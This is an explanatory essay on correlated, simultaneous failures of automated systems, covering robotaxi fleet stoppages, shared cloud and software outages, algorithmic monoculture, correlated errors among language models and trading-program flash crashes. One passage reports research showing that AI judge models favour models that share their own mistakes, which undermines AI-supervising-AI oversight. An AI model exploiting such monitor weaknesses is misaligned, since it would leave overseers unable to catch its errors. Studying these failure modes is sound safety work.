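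Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He seems right about the backlog, since managers decide how many operators to employ and when to withdraw the fleet. But the cars created the load by requesting help so often. Fewer operators would have been needed if the cars had been more adaptable, and enough operators could have prevented most of the harm from the cars' limited adaptability.

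The Wuhan stoppage looks more like the failure of a shared component. Nobody has reported unusual road conditions that night, so the cars could probably still handle the roads. Other software can stop in the same way when a shared cloud service goes down. Adaptability would not have prevented such a fault, but it might have limited the damage. A taxi driver who loses contact with the dispatcher can still drive to the kerb, whereas many of Baidu's cars stopped in live lanes.

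### Safe for one car, unsafe for a fleet

Companies can reply that a driverless car in doubt ought to stop. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. For a single car, stopping is usually right, because a two-minute wait is a minor inconvenience to other drivers, while a wrong guess at a dark junction could kill someone. Moving out of the way can also be dangerous. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

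The argument assumes that other traffic can get around the stopped car, which becomes less likely as more cars stop. Suppose a city has 2,000 junctions and an ambulance can choose between two routes, each passing through 20 junctions that the other avoids. One stopped car, at a random junction, has a 1% chance of blocking the shorter route, and then the ambulance takes the longer one. If 100 cars stop at random junctions, the chance that at least one of them blocks the shorter route is

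1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and the chance that the ambulance finds both routes blocked is about 40%. With one stopped car, that chance was zero. The example exaggerates in one respect, since an ambulance can often squeeze past a stopped car. But robotaxis also gather on busy streets, which makes blockages there more likely than random placement would suggest.

An emergency makes this worse because it can stop the cars and increase the need for clear roads at the same time. San Francisco warned in its filing that after an earthquake, gas leaks could start fires while stalled cars stand on evacuation routes. Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Neither actual event came close to a catastrophe, and San Francisco's filing does not attribute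 any death or injury to the stalled cars.

Zhu thinks cars that lose contact should ideally pull over to the roadside. Smith wants the engineering standard for automated driving to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human would not is arguably not at Level 4, the level at which a car needs no human to step in. Such a rule would help, but each car would still act independently. A person or program would also have to decide which car should move first when several block one another.

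### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo told the commission in January 2026 that its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there receive that information and make fewer requests about dark signals. An alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase, so they can act before the backlog gets long. The company later told city supervisors that it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

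These are sensible remedies for a blackout, and only another large blackout would test them properly. The stoppages reported later in 2026 had other causes. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, and some ran out of charge and needed towing (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). In November, several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These events suggest that the remedies were specific to blackouts, but do not show that the remedies failed.

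Days after the flooding, Waymo paused its rides across the Bay Area before a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing early is probably the most reliable way to prevent a mass stoppage, but it requires advance notice, and substation fires and earthquakes happen without warning. It also leaves people without the service during the storm, which matters more if they depend on it.

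Waymo's fleet has grown to more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation. The number of requests in a blackout grows in proportion to the number of cars caught in it, unless each car sends fewer. San Francisco has therefore asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet, and joint exercises with public agencies to test them. Waymo said in January that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address.

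## Why separately built systems fail at the same time

Waymo's cars stopped together partly because they ran the same software and waited for answers from the same remote staff. Having several robotaxi companies makes a city safer only if their failures are largely independent, so that one company's cars can keep moving when another's stop. But separately built systems often have more in common than people might expect.

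### How much a shared error costs

Suppose a bakery supplies 100 sandwich shops in stations. Each shop sells about 150 sandwiches a day and has its own program to forecast its sales, which is typically wrong by about 20. The bakery only needs to get the total right, so a forecast that is 20 too high cancels out one that is 20 too low.

Write s² for the variance of each program's error, which is the average squared error if the forecasts are right on average. Write r for the average correlation between two programs' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the programs always err by the same amount in the same direction. To get the variance of the average of N errors, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by N². There are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances that average r·s², so

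variance of the average error = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] ÷ N² = (1 − r)·s²/N + r·s²

With 100 shops and r = 0, this variance is 0.01s². The average error is typically a tenth of a single program's error, or 2 sandwiches per shop, so the bakery's total is wrong by about 200. With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.005s² + 0.5s² = 0.505s², so the average error is typically about 14 sandwiches per shop and the total is wrong by about 1,420. If the bakery keeps enough spare bread for 600 sandwiches and the errors follow a bell curve, it runs short about once in two years when r = 0 and about one day in three when r = 0.5.

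More shops would hardly help. With 1,000 shops instead of 100, (1 − r)·s²/N falls from 0.005s² to 0.0005s², but r·s² is still 0.5s². Each error has a private part and a shared part, which might come from a rain forecast that every program uses. The private parts are high in some shops and low in others, so they mostly cancel. The shared part is the same in every shop, so averaging doesn't reduce it. At r = 0.5, averaging 100 programs is about as good as averaging two independent ones.

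Even when the average correlation between failures is low, there can be a serious risk that all the systems fail together. Suppose 100 systems each fail independently on one day in a hundred, but a rare event, which happens on one day in a thousand, makes all of them fail. The correlation between any two systems is only about 0.09, yet all 100 will fail together roughly once every three years. About half of all two-year records would contain no such day, and an estimate of the correlation from one of those records would be approximately zero.

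### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Safety engineers have long hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program independently, and the versions vote on each answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an imaginary anti-missile system that decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs.

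Each program was right on more than 99% of inputs, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

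Separate development helped, because most failures affected only one program and a vote among the programs would have corrected them. But an engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of about ten. Although the programs shared no code, they had the same specification and the same hard cases, and their programmers had similar training.

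### The same model and the same data

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. If two banks give the same model the same application, they will normally get the same answer, right or wrong. Buyers cannot always tell when they are relying on similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

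Commercial systems from different companies also tend to fail on the same cases. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined services from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM between 2020 and 2022. They used eleven datasets covering speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of written text, with three competing services for each task. On one set of spoken digits, the services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If these failures were independent, all three would fail on

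0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 2.7%

of recordings. They actually failed together on 12.9%. The gap was much larger in a dataset of 30,000 spoken commands, where each service was right more than 90% of the time. Independence implies that about one command would defeat all three, but about 300 did.

When one company improved its service, it did little to help the people whom every service had failed. Cases that all three services got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. In one comparison, Amazon's service corrected 303 errors, and at least one competitor had already been right in every case.

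Some of this may reflect hard cases, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but Toups and colleagues report that they easily labelled a sample of facial expressions that every service had misclassified. Toups said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that they could not establish why the services failed together because the companies had not disclosed their models or training data. Replacing people with AI does not necessarily make failures more correlated. On one set of skin images, the diagnoses of two dermatologists coincided, in both success and failure, even more than those of three AI models.

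Overlapping training data is a plausible cause in many cases, and Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show how it can work. Suppose a small group of creditworthy people makes up one in a thousand applicants, and a lender trains its model on 1,000 past cases. The chance that nobody from the group is in the data is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A lending model trained on data with no examples from a particular group may reject everyone in that group. Suppose the group makes up one in 1,000 borrowers. If ten lenders share a dataset of 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance that it includes nobody from the group, which would leave all ten models with the same gap. If each lender collects its own 1,000 cases, the chance that all ten have the gap is about 1 in 22,000. A shared dataset of 10,000 cases would give the same low chance, so sharing data is less of a problem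 when there is enough of it, although no amount of past data will include a situation that has never occurred.

Cohen and colleagues also consider the cheaper remedy of training several models on the same data with different random choices. This helps if a model's failure depends on those choices, as it can when training is underspecified. Variation between models is a nuisance for a developer who has to choose one, but it makes everyone's models less likely to fail together. Retraining does little if the failure comes from a gap in the data. For example, retraining FourCastNet from five random starting points did not make up for the strong cyclones missing from its training data.

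### Better models, more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared pairs of language models on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a fairly weak baseline, because both people and models tend to pick some wrong answers more often than others.

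Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common, as one would expect. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that chance would produce:

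similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right, and each question has ten options. Independent models would give the same answer about 81% of the time. If these two agree 90% of the time, they are 9 points above that level out of a possible 19, so their similarity is 9 ÷ 19, or about 0.47. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, whose cause remains unknown.

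These two studies are only partly independent because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard. Kim and colleagues did, however, find the pattern in their other data too. The models are also well over a year old, and multiple-choice questions poorly represent the work companies now give to AI.

Joint failures can become rarer even as models become more similar. Two independent models that are each right half the time will both be wrong on 25% of questions, while two models that are each right 90% of the time and always fail together will both be wrong on only 10%. In the formula, r has gone up but s² has gone down. However, the second model is no longer useful as a check on the first, because it catches none of the remaining errors.

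This matters when companies use one AI model to supervise another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and the judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models 67%. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

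Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation (r) of 0.77. At that value of r, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

This probably overstates how far the models share flaws. Two people who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors by Spiro's measure, though neither has made a mistake. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that unpredictable events don't fully explain the models' correlation, but those figures come from earlier research. He found no clear sign that the models had influenced people's forecasts on the same website, though his test would probably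 have missed a small effect.

All these studies test whether the same case defeats several systems. A person whose accent no speech service recognizes may suffer for years without anything others would call an outage. Many systems fail at the same time only if the difficult case reaches all of them at once, as when a blackout turns off traffic lights across a city.

### The same live inputs

Systems with different code and different training data can still fail together if they read the same information while running. Suppose the 100 sandwich shops all get their expected passenger numbers from the railway company, whose counter breaks one night and reports zero. Every shop's program will forecast no sales the next morning. Another forecasting program would receive the same zero, so the shops need a second source of passenger numbers or a rule that rejects an implausible zero.

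The input can also be correct but unusual. If the railway really does close, all the forecasts of zero are right, and better forecasting cannot solve the bakery's problem. So when many systems act alike, they may share an error or they may be responding sensibly to the same fact. The strain on a shared resource may be the same in both cases.

### The same supplier

Two large outages show how a shared supplier can connect otherwise unrelated organisations. Both involved automated systems in situations their designers had not prepared them for, though neither involved a learned model.

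Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. According to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a disruption began late on 19 October 2025 with DynamoDB, a database that many customers and other AWS services use. Computers connect to DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system, a kind of address book for the internet. One AWS program regularly drew up new lists of DynamoDB's addresses. Three copies of another program, in separate locations, put the latest list into use, so the work could continue if one copy failed.

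That night, one copy ran unusually slowly, so its list was long out of date by the time it was installed. This list replaced a newer one that another copy had installed. The other copy was meanwhile deleting old lists, and it deleted this one even though it was now in use. The deletion left DynamoDB's main address in the region blank. It also prevented all three copies from installing a new list, so staff had to restore the record by hand.

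Customers could not connect to DynamoDB for nearly three hours, and some other services took until the following afternoon to recover. When the database returned, the service that starts new virtual servers had such a large backlog that its tasks timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. Engineers had to restrict new work before the service could catch up. The three copies had protected AWS against a fault in one location, but they all followed the same rule about deleting old lists, and the problem arose from the way they interacted.

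The security company CrowdStrike caused a more widespread failure on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon software monitors customers' computers for attacks and regularly receives new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, one type of rule could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The mismatch stayed hidden through months of normal use because earlier rules had not depended on the twenty-first piece. When a new rule did, the software tried to read memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

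CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many were at airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that crashed each time they started, because they often could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Staff had to fix many of them one at a time.

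After a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages. If it had first sent that update to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Staged release leaves everyone with the same supplier and software, but it prevents a bad update from reaching them all at once. It would not help with a fault that is already installed everywhere and is triggered only by an unusual input.

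A large supplier may still be more reliable than the alternatives. Suppose 100 firms would each lose ten hours a year, on different days, if they ran their own servers, and five hours a year, all at the same time, if they shared a supplier. Sharing halves the total time lost, which is better for firms whose customers can wait. But it may be worse if the firms are each other's fallbacks, as hospitals are, because patients can't go to another hospital if every hospital's computers are down.

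### Why firms might choose a shared algorithm anyway

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms can choose monoculture even when it is bad for them. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

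In a small case of the model, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. When a firm uses its own judgement, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5. The algorithm is slightly more accurate, so its multiplier is 0.46. If both firms use their own judgement, each hires someone worth 1.241 on average. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 1.277. If a firm's rival has already switched, the firm averages 1.229 by keeping its own judgement and 1.236 by switching. Switching is better whatever the rival does, so both firms switch and average 1.236, slightly less than the 1.241 they started with.

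The loss occurs because the firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up from the same ranking the first firm used, including any mistakes in it. A separate ranking might have corrected some of those mistakes. The first firm is also more likely to have taken the best candidate, since it used a better ranking.

The loss in this example is less than 0.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on such losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. But these models include no shocks, so they matter for simultaneous failure mainly because of what they imply about incentives. If firms will adopt a shared algorithm that makes them slightly worse off every day, they will probably also adopt one whose main drawback is a rare failure whose harm falls partly on other people.

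### Doubts about the objections to monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars think. The best-known objection to monoculture is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it ranks badly won't find work anywhere. They reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Monoculture may change who those ten are, but it doesn't increase their number.

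The reply is good for hiring, and it makes one of Kim and colleagues' results less important. They simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model, and about 20% of applicants got no interview. With unrelated rankings, the figure would be close to zero. But the firms would presumably have made the same number of hires either way.

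This debate is about fairness to individuals, and the reply does not apply to simultaneous failure. The number of working hospitals or payment systems is not fixed, so nothing guarantees that some will keep running when others stop. Hedden and Raghavan limit their results to settings like hiring, lending and college admissions. They mention that planting a single crop risks losing the whole harvest, and warn against condemning algorithms because of a quick analogy, but they do not model a shock that makes a shared algorithm fail everywhere.

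They also discuss whether monoculture affects people's ability to improve their prospects or encourages them to game the system, and think these considerations can count for or against monoculture. Gaming is somewhat relevant to simultaneous failure, since an input that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive the others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* for AI agents that share vulnerabilities because their underlying models are similar.

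Arguments for using many algorithms often assume that their errors are unrelated, but Hedden and Raghavan think this is implausible for people and algorithms alike. Replacing one shared model with many different ones would therefore realistically lower the correlation between errors from r = 1 to something above 0. If the correlation is still 0.7, switching to a hundred different models reduces the variance of the average error by only about 30%. This weakens the case for diversity as a remedy, and it means the danger of joint failure remains when no single model dominates.

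They suggest that a monoculture could instead use an *ensemble*, a single algorithm that combines the scores of many. In their simulations of hiring, an ensemble that every firm shared chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. However, the simulated errors were independent, which is when averaging works best. If every firm also depends on one company to run the ensemble, a fault like the one at AWS would stop all of them, however varied the models inside it are.

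## Flash crashes: how trading programs turned a sale into a collapse

The joint failures described so far mostly had a common cause, such as a blackout, a shared supplier or a gap in the training data. Trading programs can also trigger one another's sales, because each sale changes the prices that other programs read. This happened in American markets on 6 May 2010, during the Flash Crash. Share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fall had erased $1 trillion of market value at its lowest point.

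### A program that sold 9% of the volume

The standard account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the agencies that regulate American futures and securities. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints most of its summary. At 2:32 p.m. that day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against further losses. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, so a company that sells it gains when the index falls.

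The company left the selling to a program whose main instruction was to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

This rule works well in a normal market. Heavy trading usually means many buyers, so a large seller can sell faster without pushing the price down much. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) reports that E-mini volume on the three days before 6 May averaged 2.4 million contracts over 405 minutes, or about 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken roughly two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000. It sold them all in 20 minutes that day.

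The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it used both human traders and programs that accounted for price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

The market was also unusually weak on 6 May. Investors were worried about Greek debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting orders to buy the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

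### Volume without buyers

Many of the first contracts probably went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and seldom hold much. These firms accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly buying and quickly reselling.

The fund's program counted all this trading as volume. Suppose it sells 100 contracts to one firm, which sells them to a second, which sells them to a third. The volume is 300, so the program sells another 27 contracts, even though nobody has yet bought the first 100 to keep. If the contracts change hands 11 times, the volume is 1,100 and the program sells another 99, so its first sale has led to a second of almost the same size.

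The real trading was messier than this, but the regulators describe the same pattern. As volume rose, the program sold faster, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The value of waiting buy orders dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

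The program's sales depended on a relation between volume and willing buyers that no longer held, just as the sandwich shop's forecasts depended on an outdated pattern after the rival kiosk opened. A person watching the price could have seen that something was wrong, but the program did not take price into account.

### Feedback gain

*Feedback gain*, written g, is the size of the next round's response divided by the size of the change that triggered it. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 2%, and each fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall g times as large. The total fall is

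2% × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 2% ÷ (1 − g)

If g = 0.5, prices fall by 2%, then 1%, then 0.5% and so on, for a total of 4%. If g = 0.9, they fall by 2%, then 1.8%, then 1.62%, and the total is 20%. If g = 1, every round brings another 2% and the sum has no limit. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. In practice the selling ends when the programs have nothing left to sell, new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading. (For large falls the percentages don't simply add up, but the pattern is the same.)

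A small increase in g adds much more to the total fall when g is already high. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the fall from 4% to 5%, while raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 20% to 40%.

The gain depends on how much the programs sell after a fall and how far each sale moves the price:

g = contracts sold per 1% fall × percentage fall per contract sold

The second factor grows when buyers leave. Suppose the effect of each sale on the price is inversely proportional to the value of waiting buy orders, and g was 0.4 on the morning of 6 May. By 2:30 p.m., g would have risen to about 0.9 without anyone changing a program, and the same shock would have caused a fall six times as large.

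These values are illustrative, and the formula assumes that g stays the same from one round to the next. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives the same formula but points out that large sales usually move prices less than proportionally. If selling four times as much only doubles the fall, g declines as selling grows and the cascade limits itself. If buyers panic and withdraw, g rises instead.

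### How the fall reached shares

Arbitrageurs, who profit when two prices that should match differ, carried the fall into the stock market. They bought the cheap E-mini and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds those shares. This usually helps by spreading a large sale over more buyers, but on 6 May it contributed to a fall of over 6% in SPY in less than five minutes.

Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after sudden price moves so that staff could investigate. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades and whether their computers could handle the load. Some feared a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to manual trading, but their traders could follow only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A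 significant number of firms withdrew completely.

Pausing protected each firm, just as stopping usually protects the people around a single robotaxi. When many firms paused at once, though, some sell orders found no real buyers. Market makers had to keep quoting prices even if they did not want to trade, so some posted placeholder quotes as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Orders to trade at any available price went through at those quotes. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 p.m. values. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier prices.

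The crash therefore involved both ways a single system can fail, since the fund's program did harm when it kept selling, as did the market makers' programs when they stopped trading.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange, called Stop Logic, halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it is meant to keep automatic sell orders from triggering one another and pushing the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, that range was 6 index points, or a little over half a percent. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopens trading with an auction that sets a single starting price.

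The five-second pause was too short for most people to reassess the market, but it interrupted the rapid reselling and gave buy orders time to accumulate. The price stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its level before the plunge. Shares took longer to recover because buyers returned only after checking their data and systems. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though nobody can be sure that the market would have kept falling without it.

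The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it made more than half of its sales during the recovery. Its selling alone was therefore not enough to make prices fall. Its sales before 2:45 did so much damage because so few buyers remained.

### What the fast traders did and did not cause

High-frequency traders got much of the blame. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, using records that identified each account. They found that the relation between high-frequency traders' purchases and price movements did not change significantly while prices were falling. Over the four days, high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Together, the two groups could not have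 absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts without behaving very differently from usual.

However, in an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling. Both findings can be true, because quickly reselling a few thousand contracts is harmless when other buyers are waiting but pushes the price down further when the market has run out of buyers. The programs did what they did on any other day, as one would expect from a learned or programmed skill when conditions change.

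The fund's responsibility is also disputed. The futures exchange's operator said the sale was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of volume while it lasted. But much of that volume was reselling. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings for longer than a few minutes sold over 80,000 contracts, while buyers who wanted to increase theirs for that long bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, those sellers would have sold slightly fewer contracts than those buyers bought. This comparison is rough, since some buyers may have come only because the price had dropped, but it suggests the fund's sale mattered a great deal.

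In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his program kept about $200 million of sell orders in the market and changed or replaced them 19,000 times. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. His orders probably made the market look weaker than it was, and programs that used the list of waiting orders could not distinguish his from genuine ones. However, he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he had switched his program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so he was probably one contributor among several.

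### The crash of 1987

This kind of feedback does not require fast machines. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day fall ever. According to Kohli, investors at the time had $60–90 billion of shares under *portfolio insurance*, a method of limiting losses by selling as prices fall.

One simple version keeps shareholdings at three times the amount by which a portfolio exceeds a chosen minimum. Suppose a portfolio is worth $100 million and the minimum is $80 million, so it holds $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the portfolio is worth $94 million and its shares $54 million. The rule now allows only

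3 × ($94 million − $80 million) = $42 million

in shares, so the manager sells $12 million. This is sensible for one investor, because the market can easily absorb a sale of that size. If portfolios worth $60 billion follow the same rule, the same 10% fall triggers sales of $7.2 billion, and those sales lower prices further.

In 1987 people still carried out many of the trades, and the fall took a whole day. Fast programs can go through the same rounds of selling in minutes, which leaves people little time to step in. But the speed of a crash does not determine how long the damage lasts. In 2010 the market recovered most of its sudden fall within half an hour, whereas after the 1987 crash it took about two years to regain its earlier peak.

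It is unclear how much of the 1987 crash was due to portfolio insurance. Most of the world's large stock markets also fell by over 20% that month, including many where portfolio insurance was rare. It may have made the American market fall faster without being the main cause.

### A faulty program and a crowded strategy

Two other episodes help distinguish the danger of bad software from the danger of many firms doing the same thing. In late July 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. When the software went into use on 1 August, the marker it used for customers' orders activated an old, abandoned function on that server. The function kept sending orders because it no longer registered that customers' orders had been filled.

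Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, because those servers then began to run the old function too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million and needed outside investors to rescue it.

The rest of the market had little trouble. Some share prices moved sharply, but the failure did not spread because other firms' systems were independent of Knight's. Those firms did not have its software fault and could trade against its mistaken orders.

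In August 2007, many quantitative funds lost money although their software seems to have worked as intended. These funds use statistical models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suspected that one or more large funds had sold quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and closing bets against other shares raised the prices of shares those funds had also bet against. Funds that had made no mistake lost money, and some had to reduce their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same direction.

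Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' actual trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. It lost almost 7% in three days, even though the market rose on the first two, and then recovered most of the loss on the fourth. The recovery supports their explanation, because prices would be less likely to bounce back so quickly if bad news about the companies had caused the losses.

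Better testing could have prevented Knight's loss, but it would have done little for the funds of 2007. They were in danger because so many others held the same shares, and no fund could find that out by testing its own program.

### When trading halts help

In the weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. American exchanges now use price bands, which block trades at prices too far from the share's recent average. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. Exchanges used it four times in March 2020.

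A trading halt can weaken the feedback if it gives buyers time to return. On 24 August 2015, halts made it harder for them to do so. American shares opened sharply lower after falls in China, and exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they could not do this safely while the fund or some of its shares were not trading. Some funds fell by more than 30%, although the shares they held had fallen much less.

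Halts can also make people sell sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. When the market reopened after the first stop, investors knew that another 2% fall would leave them unable to sell until the next day, so each had a reason to sell before the others did. On both 4 and 7 January, the day's loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the rule after four days. Worries about China's economy and currency would probably have lowered prices anyway, but the rule seems to have sped up the selling.

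The five-second halt of 2010 avoided these problems because it was too short to trap anyone who needed cash and ended with an auction that brought waiting buyers and sellers together. But a halt that short may do little when the bad news is real and buyers need hours to work out what shares are worth.

### A proposed emergency stop for AI traders

Supervisors are now considering whether AI agents need similar safeguards. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed the risks of a financial system that acts more autonomously (Breeden, 2026). She warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond in the same way to the same triggers, the Business Times reported in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The Bank is studying whether it needs circuit breakers or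 "kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. It is also working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulations to find which features of agents lead to herding.

The danger still lies mostly in the future. According to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Breeden said that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. She also thought it unrealistic to have a person approve every action an agent takes.

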